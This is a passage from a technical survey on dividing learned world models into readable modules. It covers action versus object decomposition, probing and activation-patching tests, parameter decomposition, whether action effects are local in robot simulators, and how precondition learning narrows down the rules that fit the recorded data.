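Wang and colleagues tested this on a grid world with four agents, measuring how cleanly each slot matched one agent. FLAM scored 0.91, two earlier object-based methods scored 0.85 and 0.81, and random numbers scored 0.32. When they made two of the agents always take the same action and gave FLAM three slots, it put that pair into one slot, wherever the two agents stood. The modules therefore depend on how things happened to move in the training videos. Two cars that always moved together in the data could end up in one module, even though a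 driver could separate them at any time.

Across four simulated datasets and one of real driving, FLAM's predicted frames had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 34.9, where higher is better. The best earlier method got 29.1, and the image encoder and decoder limit the score to about 37.1. The gap was narrower on the driving videos, at 19.7 against 18.1. But each method that uses latent actions first inferred them from the real future frames, so these scores measure how well FLAM reproduces a future from its latent actions, which is easier than forecasting what the cars will do.

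FLAM's latent actions are unlabelled, and they exist for a game's enemies as well as the player. To connect them to real commands, Wang and colleagues trained a decoder on a few labelled frames, used it to label a million more, and trained a second network to play from those. With 10,000 labelled frames, the average score in the game Bigfish was 8.8, compared with 3.6 when learning from the labelled frames alone. With 1,000, the method made little difference in one of the two games tested.

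### Moving a background to another robot

If the reusable part is the world rather than the action, it should be possible to keep the world's module and replace the robot. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BRICKS-WM* with simulated bodies that walk, run or hop. Their model has three parts. The agent's part predicts the body's next state from its current state and the action. An interface turns the action and the body's new state into four numbers, $z$. The background's part predicts the next background from the current one and $z$, and never receives the action or the body's state.

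One experiment tested what the interface carries by varying one of its four numbers in a regular wave while the model predicted images of a running cheetah. The floor in those images rose and fell. Varying each of the four numbers in turn changed background pixels 3.7 to 5.2 times as often as foreground pixels.

For the transfer, Zhang, Cao and colleagues froze the image encoder, the decoder and the core of the background model. They trained a new agent part and interface from scratch, added a small adapter, and let the background model's output layers adjust. The table shows scores after 500,000 steps in the new task. The last two columns show DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 without transfer.

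| Background from | New task | With reused background | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | Walker, running | 746 | 636 | 662 |
| Walker, running | Walker, walking | 940 | 958 | 952 |
| Walker, walking | Hopper, hopping | 321 | 281 | 194 |
| Walker, running | Hopper, hopping | 97 | 281 | 194 |
| Hopper, hopping | Walker, running | 309 | 636 | 662 |

Of the 12 transfers they tried, only two beat both models trained from scratch. The clearer win is from walking to running, but only the task changes there, not the body. The other is from the walker to the hopper, and its lead of 40 points is well within the margin of error of 100. The evidence for reusing a background with a new body is therefore weak so far.

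The design also assumes that the body affects the background but not the reverse. The ground pushes back on a real foot, but the model has no channel from the background to the body, so the agent's part of the model has to approximate such effects. Zhang, Cao and colleagues accept this limitation so that they can detach the background, and they acknowledge that the design may not work where the robot and objects strongly affect each other.

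### When the two ways of dividing agree

In the room, each action affects only one component. Grouping the six action rules by component therefore produces the object modules without splitting any rule, so it makes little difference whether one divides by action or by object. ACF's guarantee of finding the right variables relies on a similar assumption about what each action affects.

The Mars rover is different:

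| Command | Navigation | Battery and temperature | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | position changes | battery drains | no effect |
| Heat | no effect | temperature rises, battery drains | no effect |
| Neither | position stays the same | both follow the weather and their own state | changes by itself |

Each row of this table is an action module, and each column is an object module. Driving has entries in two columns, so a module for driving would have to include some of the battery's behavior, and the battery's module would have to include some of driving's effects. The room would have the same problem if its state recorded where the key is instead of whether the robot carries it, because every move with the key in hand would then change two components. Contact between objects makes such cases common, since pushing one box may also push the box behind it.

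### Looking up an action in a model made of objects

One objection to dividing by object is that safety auditors often ask about actions. Before allowing a rover to drive at night, an auditor would want to know everything that driving could do, and a model divided by object spreads the answer over several modules.

The answer is still there, and a program can collect it. For a given state $s$, it runs each module $i$ with the action $a$ and again with the null action $a_0$, and lists the modules whose predictions differ:

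$$\Psi(s, a) = \{\, i : T_i(s'_i \mid s, a) \neq T_i(s'_i \mid s, a_0) \,\}.$$

This is the action's effect set. Repeating the comparison for every state of the room identifies the four states in which "toggle door" makes a difference. The features these four states share are the action's precondition.

Some object models almost provide a list of an action's effects. *SCOUT* (2026), a system for planning when some objects are out of sight, predicts whether an action would move each object and how far. The objects it marks as moving form the list. But *SCOUT* handles only rigid objects that neither appear nor disappear, and it doesn't represent their orientation, so rotating a valve in place would not show up.

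Effects that pass from one module to another take more care to measure. The background module of Zhang, Cao and colleagues never receives the action, so a program that changed only the action and kept $z$ fixed would find no effect on the background. The program has to run the modules in order and pass each changed output to the next. In FIOC-WM, a command may move only the arm at the first step and the kettle at the next, so the auditor also has to decide how many steps to follow.

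Even then, the result is a list of effects in particular states. To get a general rule about driving, one could use the modules to generate thousands of examples and give them to a rule learner like that of Pasula and colleagues. The rule would be easier to read than the modules but would only approximate them, so the auditor would still have to check it against the modules.

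## The case for interpreting an undivided network

Most world models in use are undivided, and an auditor who has to check one usually had no say in its training, so they can only work with whatever structure training produced. Even Zhang and colleagues, who train their network with a separate world part, discard that part before planning with the network.

Rules or programs learned from the same records might not match the network's predictions in situations that the records rarely cover. The network may also organize its predictions by something other than action. For example, the same weights might detect that the robot is next to an object it can operate, such as the key or the door. "Pick up" and "toggle door" would then share those weights, and a description with one module per action would show two mechanisms where the network has one.

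Many built-in modules, such as ACF's energy functions, are themselves neural networks, so somebody still has to interpret them. Searching a trained network for structure could fail, because the network may contain none simple enough for a person to understand.

### Reading a value and changing it

One way to search is with a probe, a small model that uses a network's internal numbers to estimate something the researcher already knows, such as the ball's position in a video game. Researchers often score probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

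*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes two undivided models, IRIS and DIAMOND, of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from a random image. The table shows the best linear probe scores in Breakout, next to the scores of a probe given only the pixels.

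| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

We learn little about the networks from the perfect scores for the paddle, because a probe does just as well on the raw image. The ball is more informative, but in IRIS a probe already scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position from the encoder, before the transformer has predicted anything, so the probe mostly shows what the encoder stores.

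A network can also store a value without using it. In the earlier example, the records never show the robot trying the door without the key. The images show whether the robot has the key, so the encoder may well store this, and a probe could read it perfectly. But the part of the network that predicts the door can do so correctly without the value, since toggling at the door always worked in the records.

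Finding out whether a network uses a value requires changing the value and seeing what happens. Zhang did this in IRIS by shifting the numbers in one layer along the direction that a probe had found for the ball or the paddle. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions. The correlations also measure only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

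### A faithfulness test for the door

In a faithfulness test, someone works out from a description how a network's predictions should respond to a change inside it, then makes the change and compares. Take the description "toggling a closed door opens it if the network's 'has key' value is yes, and otherwise does nothing." One can test it in four steps:

1. Give the network a state in which the robot is at the closed door with the key, and save its internal numbers. Suppose it predicts that toggling opens the door with probability 0.95.
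2. Give it the same state without the key. The probability is now 0.05.
3. Run the second case again, but replace the "has key" value with the one saved from the first.
4. Compare the new prediction with the other two.

This is called activation patching. If the probability rises to 0.86, the patch has recovered (0.86 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 90% of the difference that the key makes.

The test also needs controls. Three invented networks might predict the following probabilities of an open door. In every row, the robot is at the closed door without the key.

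| Action and edit | Should the door open? | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle, no edit | no | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Toggle, "has key" changed to yes | yes | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Toggle, random edit of the same size | no | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Do nothing, "has key" changed to yes | no | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

A probe might read "has key" perfectly in all three networks, but the description is right only about network A. Network B makes its predictions without using the key, as does the network trained on records without failed attempts. Network C gives the same results as A in the first two rows, but almost any disturbance makes it predict an open door. The last row shows whether the edit also disturbs the natural dynamics. In network A, the edit changes only the effect of "toggle door".

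A failed test is harder to interpret. After the edit, the network may represent the key as both carried by the robot and lying on the floor, a combination that never occurred in training. The network might also store information about the key in two places, so changing one copy could have little effect even though the network uses that information.

### Changing a velocity inside a trained model

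In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran a much more demanding test of this kind. Their world consists of two discs that move around a box and can collide. The model updates 192 internal numbers at every step. Liu and Chen asked whether a single edit to these numbers could make the model continue as if one disc had a different velocity.

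1. They showed the model 1,024 pairs of histories that were the same up to a certain step, where one disc's velocity differed in one direction. They subtracted the internal numbers of each pair.
2. They found the few directions, in the space of 192 numbers, that account for most of these differences.
3. They fitted a linear formula that says how far to move along each direction, given the current positions and velocities and the desired change.
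4. They applied the edit once, then let the model predict 12 further steps without any new observations.

One or two directions weren't enough. Four was the smallest number they tried that met criteria fixed in advance, both with and without collisions. They then repeated the procedure unchanged on three newly trained models. Two passed, with 87% to 100% of test cases meeting every criterion. The third did well with collisions (97%) but not without them (71%). Random edits of the same size failed in all three models, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or at the wrong time also failed to produce the intended future.

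When Liu and Chen tried to change a disc's position instead, the edit would have looked successful without the controls. The predictions met the basic accuracy criterion in all three models tested, but they also met it after a random edit and after no edit.

The four directions are a convenient place to make a change, but they aren't a module for velocity. By Liu and Chen's measure, only 2% to 3% of an edit's influence stays within the four directions after one step, and the rest spreads through the other numbers. The four directions also differ in each newly trained model. The main models were trained on trajectories with edited velocities, and an auditor can't expect that of a model somebody else built.

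The main limitation for the question of action modules is that every action in the test was zero. Liu and Chen showed that an edit can change what the model predicts when no action is applied, but they didn't test whether an edit changes the predicted effect of an action, as the door test would.

### Using the same tests on different models

Researchers often have to rewrite such tests for each type of world model, because the usual software for inspecting language models does not support actions or imagined futures. In June 2026, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues released WorldModelLens, a common interface presented in *One Lens, Many Worlds*. Every model must provide four functions, which encode an observation, compute the next state, set up an initial state and draw a sample. Reconstructing images, predicting rewards and similar abilities are optional. A researcher can then write activation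 patching once, using these functions, and apply it to any model that provides them.

The software also includes a faithfulness score for rankings of which internal numbers matter most. One removes the top-ranked numbers one at a time and averages the drop in the prediction:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} (m_0 - m_k),$$

where $m_k$ is the prediction after removing the top $k$ numbers. If the predicted chance of an open door falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, the score is (0 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.4. If the two top-ranked numbers hardly matter, the score is close to 0.

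Challagundla and colleagues provide adapters for nine models, including IRIS and three versions of Dreamer. But they demonstrated the full set of analyses on only one, I-JEPA, which predicts hidden parts of a still image and takes no actions. They compared I-JEPA's attention weights, which set how much the network draws on each patch of the image, with an estimate of how much the prediction depends on each patch. In three of four layers, the two were not reliably correlated. Explaining the predictions by the patches with the most attention would therefore often have been wrong.

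With the interface in place but inactive, I-JEPA ran about 12% slower. Recording every internal number made it almost seven times slower. The function for the next state accepts an action, so one could write the door test in this software, but the I-JEPA demonstration doesn't show how well that would work. Some adapters also rebuild a model's design without loading its published weights, which an auditor needs.

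### Patterns that training produces

The tests so far each start from a named variable. In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) found structure that nobody had labelled. Their model is a version of LeWM, to which Zhang and colleagues added their world part. Nearly every number in LeWM's latent state is nonzero. LpWM's training makes many of them exactly zero and the rest positive, but doesn't specify what any of them should represent.

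In one test, a dot moves across a floor divided into zones, each of which pushes the dot with a different force. The pattern of which numbers in the network were above zero identified the zone with 94% to 99% accuracy. The sizes of the numbers were a better guide to the dot's position. The pattern changed at the boundaries even when the images didn't show them, so the network must have learned the zones from how the dot moved. A zone is much like a precondition, since it determines what a given command will do.

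The result was less tidy for a robot arm that moves a cube. Changes in the pattern followed the arm's motion, with a correlation of 0.87, and had almost nothing to do with the gripper touching the cube (0.05), the event one would hope they reflected. Kuang and colleagues then added a loss that favors keeping the same numbers active from one frame to the next. This raised the correlation with contact to 0.61 and lowered the correlation with arm motion to 0.40, without affecting planning. So changes in sparse latent states don't necessarily match the events a person cares about.

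These results also come from reading the pattern. To show that the network uses it, one would have to activate the numbers that belong to another zone and check whether the predicted force changes.

Kuang and colleagues also consider the extreme case in which exactly one number in the latent state is active at a time. They prove that if the next state is certain and doesn't depend too sharply on the current one, a single matrix per action is enough to approximate the world, so that $z' = P(a)\,z$. This again splits the model into one table per action. But the latent state has to grow quickly to reduce the guaranteed error, which shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$ for $d$ state variables and $N$ numbers in the latent state. Halving the guaranteed error in a world with eight variables takes 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 times as many numbers.

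### Equations for the whole model

Searching a network for structure is of limited use if the network has learned the wrong dynamics. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes that the current ways of training world models don't lead them to learn their environment's dynamics faithfully. One problem is velocity, which standard predictors fail to capture, according to Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*. Their own model predicts how fast the latent state changes:

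$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \Delta t \, f(z_t, a_t).$$

The model is trained on predictions up to 40 steps ahead. It is called faithful if predicting forward in latent space gives the same result as encoding what actually happened. This test compares the model with the world, while the door test compares a description with the model.

world2vec learned from images to control a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, scoring 826 and 895 out of 1,000. It didn't learn to balance a pole on a cart, scoring 232 compared with DreamerV3's 899.

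In these control tests, $f$ is an ordinary network. Schmidt and colleagues also describe a readable version, $f(z, a) = \Xi\,\theta(z, a)$, where $\theta$ is a list of simple terms, such as products of latent variables, and $\Xi$ contains their coefficients. A penalty pushes unneeded coefficients toward zero. For a cart with velocity $v$ and a motor command $a$, the learned equation might be $\dot v = -0.1v + 2a$. The first term would describe how the cart slows by itself, and the second would be a one-term module for the motor.

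However, Schmidt and colleagues tested this version only on systems without actions. They used 71 chaotic systems and gave the model 50 observed numbers that mix the true variables in a complicated way. For many systems, the model recovered the true variables well, up to a linear change of coordinates. They show the recovered equations for one system, chosen from the ten best-predicted because its coefficients varied least between training runs. They needed the true states to write its equations in recognizable variables, so an auditor without those states would get equations about unnamed quantities.

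### Splitting the weights

Everything above concerns the numbers a network computes as it runs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by Dan Braun and colleagues, introduced parameter decomposition. This method instead splits the network's weights, which stay the same for every input. It requires the components to add up to those weights, which is stricter than requiring them to produce the same outputs, because networks with different weights can behave the same way.

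Their first method was hard to use. Each component was as large as the entire network, and the method found the right components only if researchers guessed fairly accurately how many were active at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with much smaller ones. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

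and train them as follows:

1. For each input, small networks estimate how important each component is, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each component by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. A component with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 can shrink to almost nothing.
3. Training adjusts the components and the importance estimates so that the output still matches the original network's.
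4. A penalty pushes every $g_c$ toward zero.

In the interpretation given by *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), the vector $v_c$ determines what information a component reads, $g_c$ when it is active, and $u_c$ what it writes. This is close to the form of an action rule. In a network trained on the room, one component might be important only when the robot toggles the door with the key in hand, and what it writes might flip the door's predicted state. Then $v_c$ and $g_c$ would correspond to the precondition and $u_c$ to the effect.

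But a network's components may not look like this. The 2025 method recovered the right mechanisms in toy networks where researchers knew them in advance. Each component it finds lies within a single layer, so researchers have to group the components that belong together, which is easy only when they already know the mechanisms. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small transformers, and later work by Bushnaq and colleagues applied the approach to language models.

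That later work also explains how components can end up too coarse. In one toy network with 64 circuits in eight groups, the circuits in each group add up to a matrix that, by the method's standard, is as simple as each circuit alone. The penalty on importance therefore doesn't favor separating them, and the method produces eight components that each combine several circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues add another loss that favors simpler components, but they aren't confident it is the best choice.

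No published study appears to have applied parameter decomposition to a world model that takes actions as inputs, so it isn't known whether the components would correspond to actions, objects or anything else a person could name. A network trained on the room would be a good place to start, because the room has only 7 × 200 = 1,400 combinations of action and state. Researchers could check every component on all of them and compare the results with the seven lines that generate the room.

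## Whether actions have local effects

In the seven lines that describe the room, each action rule changes exactly one variable. Real actions can change many variables at once. For example, a robot that pulls a tablecloth may move every dish on the table, and a rule for "pull" would have to include all of them. Whether this is a problem depends on what "local" means. The assumption that actions have local effects comes in several versions, and a model may need only one of them.

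### Three versions of the assumption

An action's effects are local in the strongest sense if one short list covers everything the action can ever change. "Toggle door" meets this condition because it changes either the door or nothing.

A weaker version allows the list to differ from state to state. Suppose the room had thirty lamps and a "press" action that switches whichever lamp the robot is next to. In any one state the effect set $\Psi(s, a)$ contains at most one lamp, but over all states the action can change thirty variables.

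The last version assumes that an action's effects appear at the next time step. Turning on a kettle changes the switch immediately, but the water boils minutes later.

The five views differ in what they need:

| View | Same few variables in every state | Few variables in each state | Effects within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for each action | no | yes, to keep rules short | yes for STRIPS |
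| Programs | no | helpful | no, if programs can read the history |
| Separation inside a network | DMS only | ACF only | yes |
| Division by object or process | no | no, but objects must rarely interact | no |
| Undivided network | no | no | no |

STRIPS handles the thirty lamps with a single schema, press(x). A program could even describe the tablecloth briefly, with a loop that moves every dish. Among the neural methods, ACF's guarantee needs the strictest limit, that each action affects only one variable, although Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues let the affected variable depend on the state. DWM doesn't limit how many variables change, but it still compares acting with doing nothing over one step at a time.

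### Locality depends on the variables

Consider an arm that lies flat on a table, so gravity plays no part. It consists of two very light rods, each one meter long, with a one-kilogram weight at the far end. The arm is at rest and bent at a right angle. Its mass matrix, which relates the torques at the joints to the accelerations they cause, is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

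A unit torque at the shoulder and none at the elbow produces the accelerations

$$M^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both joints accelerate, even though the elbow motor is off. The upper arm swings and carries the forearm along without turning it, so the angle between them changes.

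Physicists often describe such an arm by its generalized momenta, which are $M$ times the joint velocities. After a tenth of a second, the velocities are about 0.1 and −0.1, so the momenta are 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 and 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. In these variables, the shoulder motor directly changes only the first momentum, and the elbow motor only the second. The same torque therefore has an effect set of two variables if we describe the arm by its joint velocities, or one if we use its momenta.

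However, momenta are harder to interpret than velocities. Here the first momentum is twice the shoulder's velocity plus the elbow's, and this formula changes as the elbow bends. Using momenta also moves the complication into the natural dynamics, where the elbow angle changes even when only the first momentum is nonzero.

Turning a camera is a more extreme case, because it can change all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image while changing only one variable of the camera's pose, the direction it faces. But a model that uses the pose also needs a description of the scene, including whatever is behind the camera, and a renderer that turns the pose and description into pixels. All actions can share the renderer, but a person who wants to know what the robot will see has to rely on it. If the model instead records each object's position relative to the camera, turning the camera changes all of those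 positions.

Whether an action has local effects therefore depends on which variables we use to describe the world. ACF looks for variables that make the effects local, but such variables may not exist. Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* to find physical parameters such as masses. They point out that a preference for few dependencies can't help if every parameter influences everything.

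### Measuring dependencies in robot simulators

*Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions on eight tasks that researchers commonly use to compare learning algorithms. The tasks, from the MuJoCo Playground suite, include balancing a pole on a cart, catching a ball in a cup and making a simulated cheetah run.

For each task, they trained an agent and recorded a million steps of its behavior. At every step they calculated the derivatives $\partial s'_i / \partial s_j$ and $\partial s'_i / \partial a_j$, which measure how much each next-state variable responds to a tiny change in each current variable and each motor command. They counted a derivative as zero if its size was below 10<sup>−12</sup>. A derivative that was zero at every step suggests that the next-state variable does not depend on that current variable or motor command.

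Across the eight tasks, none of the 348 pairs of a motor command and a next-state variable had a derivative that was always zero. Of the 1,072 pairs of a current-state variable and a next-state variable, only 67 (about 6%) did.

Most of these zeros probably have a simple cause. The cheetah's floor is the same everywhere, so its horizontal position should affect only its own next value. The cheetah has 18 state variables, so this would produce 17 zeros, which is the number found. The same reasoning gives the right number for the walker, the swimmer and a two-joint arm. It wrongly predicts zeros for the cart, perhaps because the cart's track has ends.

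The strongest version of locality fails in all eight tasks, at least in the simulator's own variables. The two-joint arm doesn't satisfy the weaker version either. Its derivatives stayed nonzero, so each motor affected both angles and both velocities at every recorded step.

In other tasks, the dependencies varied with the state. When a robotic finger touched an object, more variables influenced one another than when the object was spinning freely. The cup task had more dependencies when the string was taut than when it was loose. These patterns usually lasted several steps. This gives the weaker version some support, although the states with fewer dependencies may still have many.

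Pandaram and colleagues also found that an ordinary neural network mostly failed to learn which dependencies were missing. Even when training included the simulator's true derivatives, the network's derivatives had far fewer zeros than the simulator's. A general penalty on the network's derivatives produced more zeros but made its predictions worse.

The test is strict because its threshold of 10<sup>−12</sup> counts influences far too small for anyone to put in a rule. Even in momentum variables, the arm might fail, since the second momentum also changes slightly as the arm moves during a step. But the test can miss effects. If the finger is just short of the object, a tiny change in the command makes no difference, while a larger one would cause a collision. The recordings also come only from trained agents, which may rarely visit some states.

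### Free motion and contact

Contact matters because it changes what a command does. The command "move right" shifts a robot's hand when nothing is in the way. If the hand is against a block, the same command can also move and rotate the block. If the hand is holding the block, the two move together.

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) call these situations regimes. They trained world models on recordings of experts doing one task, then tested them on new goals in the same environment. In Push-T, for example, the expert pushes a T-shaped block to a target, while in the variant Avoid-T the agent has to move around the block. Each position and action is familiar from training, but many combinations are rare. Some models received the true state variables instead of images, so poor vision couldn't explain their failures.

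The table shows how often planning succeeded with one of these models, a transformer that uses the action to adjust its internal layers.

| Trained on | Original task | Variant with free motion | Variants with much contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 92.7% | 100% | 70.7% and 81.3% |
| Insert-Peg | 74.0% | 92.0% | 16.7% |
| Cube | 30.0% | 95.3% | 18.7% |

Success rose in every free-motion variant and fell in every contact variant. This may be partly because free motion is easier to plan, since many routes lead to the goal, so prediction error is a useful second measure. On Push-T, the model's one-step prediction error rose by a factor of 1.2 in the free-motion variant and by factors of 52 and 476 in the two contact variants. But the original error was only 0.000005, so it was still small after a 476-fold increase. Another model's error fell in the contact variant of Cube, so contact doesn't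 always make prediction worse.

Nam and colleagues explain the difference by the form of the transition function. In free motion one might write

$$z' = f(z) + g(a),$$

where $z$ is the state, $f$ describes what happens anyway, and $g$ adds the same change for an action in every state. A model that has learned $g$ in one part of the room can use it in another. Contact rules this out, because the action's effect then depends on the state and the regime. They suggest writing the next value of each variable $k$ as

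$$z'_k = T_{k,r}(u_k),$$

where $r$ is the regime and $u_k$ contains only the few states and actions that matter for variable $k$.

This form explains how a model could handle an unfamiliar situation. A block's movement may depend on the hand's position relative to the block but not on the target's position. If training covered all the relevant hand positions, moving the target creates a new overall situation but not a new input for the block's rule. Nam and colleagues prove that the total error then stays small. For example, if each of four variables is off by at most 0.01, the whole prediction is off by at most 0.02.

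They present this only as a sufficient condition. It assumes that training has already found the correct rule for each regime and that the model can tell which regime it is in, neither of which is guaranteed.

The regimes could also serve as preconditions. Four moves in three regimes would need at most twelve rules, which a person could read. But the number of regimes grows quickly if each combination of contacts counts as a separate regime. Five objects form ten pairs, each of which can be touching or not, so there are up to 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations.

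### Learning dependencies that vary by state

Some neural networks avoid listing regimes by computing at each step which objects influence which. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) does this with a transformer that treats each object as a separate unit. Its graph of influences should have an arrow between two billiard balls when they are about to collide, but not when they are on opposite sides of the table and can't affect each other at the next step.

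An ordinary transformer gives every pair of objects some attention weight, and information can still pass between them when the weight is small. SPARTAN can close the connection completely. It computes a vector $q_i$ from object $i$ and a vector $k_j$ from object $j$, then opens the connection from $j$ to $i$ with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A table $A$ records open connections as ones and closed connections as zeros. The connections depend on the current state because the vectors do.

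A transformer has several layers, so influence can also travel indirectly. The first layer might pass information from the white ball to the red one, and the second from the red ball to the blue one. SPARTAN counts all such paths by multiplying the tables for its $L$ layers:

$$\bar A = (A^L + I) \cdots (A^2 + I)(A^1 + I).$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents each object always passing information to itself. In the example, the entry for white to blue is 1, although neither layer connects them directly. Training reduces the expected number of paths as long as the prediction error stays close to that of a fully connected model.

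Lei and colleagues compared the learned arrows with the true ones in two simulated worlds. In CREATE, which contains balls, ladders and cannons, SPARTAN got an average of 1.17 arrows wrong, compared with 6.29 for an ordinary transformer and 8.77 for a model with one fixed graph. SPARTAN also predicted slightly better than both. When the researchers removed irrelevant objects, the transformer's error changed by 138% and the fixed graph's by 74%, while SPARTAN's changed less. In a version of Pong, where the dependencies hardly vary, the fixed graph was also robust to these removals.

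These graphs describe how objects affect each other, but SPARTAN's transition function doesn't take an agent's actions as input. The closest thing to an action is a unit that represents a change to the environment, such as stronger gravity. If there is a path from this unit to an object, the change affects that object directly. One could probably represent an action with a unit too, and the objects reached from it would be the action's effect set in that state. SPARTAN was also given the correct outline of each object, which a robot's camera wouldn't provide.

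Lei and colleagues describe several related methods. ELDEN uses derivatives to find the active dependencies. CoDA creates more training data by combining parts of different recordings that didn't influence each other. CAI estimates when an agent can influence its surroundings and encourages it to explore there. FCDL learns a limited collection of graphs and chooses one for each state. FCDL may be the easiest to check, because a person could go through its graphs one at a time.

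State-dependent graphs solve only part of the readability problem. An arrow from the hand to the block shows that the hand affects the block, but not which way the block will move. The graph for one step also doesn't show the general condition under which the arrow appears. In SPARTAN, that condition depends on comparing two learned vectors, so someone would still have to translate it into a precondition such as "the hand touches the block."

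### Chains of contact and delayed effects

Suppose a gripper pushes a red block, which then hits a blue one. The rule for "push" can stay short if it moves only the red block and a separate law handles the collision. The rule is then local for one step, but a reader has to follow several steps to learn that the push moves the blue block.

*WhatIf* proposes a way to follow such chains. It builds a new graph for each candidate action and recomputes the graph at every step. To compare two plans, it keeps a list of objects whose futures might differ, adding any object that has an incoming arrow under either plan. The model can then copy its earlier prediction for every object not on the list. The list can be longer than necessary, because two blocks that collide elsewhere also have incoming arrows, even if neither plan affects them. *WhatIf* describes experiments to test the method but contains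 no results yet.

Splitting a chain of effects into steps doesn't always help. If ten blocks touch in a row, pushing the first one moves all ten almost at once. The effect set is large even in one short step, and the rule has to refer to the whole row, for example with the predicate "connected to the pushed block."

Delays cause a different problem because they can hide an action's effect. If a robot switches on a kettle and the model records only whether the water is boiling, the next recorded state of the water is the same as if the robot had done nothing. Adding the water's temperature to the state fixes this, because the switch then starts a process that warms the water a little at each step. But a rule learner may fail to identify temperature as a missing variable. Rules can instead include delays, and Liang and colleagues designed *ExoPredicator* to learn and plan with delayed processes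 of this kind. A rule such as "the water boils about three minutes after the switch goes on" is easy to read, but a person also has to check what could interrupt the process.

The simplest way to handle delayed effects is to make the time step longer. With five-minute steps, the kettle boils within one step, and the rule "switching on the kettle boils the water" is easy to read. But longer steps give effects more time to spread, so effect sets tend to grow. Longer steps also leave out what happens within each step. If the water boils over after four minutes and someone wipes it up before the step ends, the rule will omit the spill.

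The meaning of an action also changes, because the models in AnyGoal predict five environment steps at a time and so take a sequence of five commands as each input. The room's seven actions would give 7<sup>5</sup> = 16,807 such sequences, far too many for one module each. Named skills such as "make tea" avoid this problem, but people have to define the skills and check that the robot carries them out as described.

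### Several actions at once

The cheetah has six motors and can use all of them in the same step. One module per motor is enough only if the motors' effects combine in a simple way.

When the two-joint arm is at rest, a unit torque at the shoulder gives accelerations of (1, −1) at the shoulder and elbow, and a unit torque at the elbow gives (−1, 2). Applied together, the torques give (0, 1), so the shoulder doesn't accelerate, although either torque alone would move it. The two modules predict this correctly because the accelerations add. Their effect sets alone would be misleading, since both list the shoulder.

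In other cases, adding the effects gives the wrong answer. Suppose a crate is too heavy for one robot to lift but not for two. Each robot's "lift" has no effect alone, so the separate modules predict that the crate stays on the floor when both robots lift together. A module for every combination of actions could avoid this error, but ten robots with seven actions each would have 7<sup>10</sup>, or about 282 million, combinations.

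A better choice of variables again makes the modules smaller. If "lift" adds an upward force, and the crate rises when the total force exceeds its weight, each robot's module needs only one line. However, that line specifies how hard the robot pulls, so a reader would also need the rule for the crate's motion to find out whether the crate rises.

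## Whether data determine one correct split

Suppose the robot's records never show it trying the door without the key. A rule that only requires the robot to be at the door then fits the records just as well as a rule that also requires the key. Two teams could train on these records and learn different modules for "toggle door", and neither could tell from its prediction error which module was right.

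### Preconditions that fit the same records

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) describes a learner that keeps track of every rule that fits the data instead of picking one. The paper assumes that the learner sees the complete state and that actions are deterministic. When an action succeeds, the learner can discard every candidate set of preconditions that wasn't fully met. When an action fails, it can discard every candidate set that was fully met, since the action should then have worked.

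The table applies this to toggling a closed door. Three facts might matter: whether the robot is at the door, whether it carries the key, and whether the lamp is on. A precondition can require any combination of these three facts and their opposites, which gives 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible preconditions, including some contradictory ones.

| Attempt | Result | Preconditions that still fit |
|---|---|---|
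| None yet | | 64 |
| At the door, with the key, lamp on | door opens | 8 |
| At the door, with the key, lamp off | door opens | 4 |
| Away from the door, with the key, lamp off | nothing happens | 2 ("at the door" and "at the door with the key") |
| At the door, without the key, lamp off | nothing happens | 1 ("at the door with the key") |

If the door had opened in the last attempt, only "at the door" would have been left, so either outcome would have settled the question.

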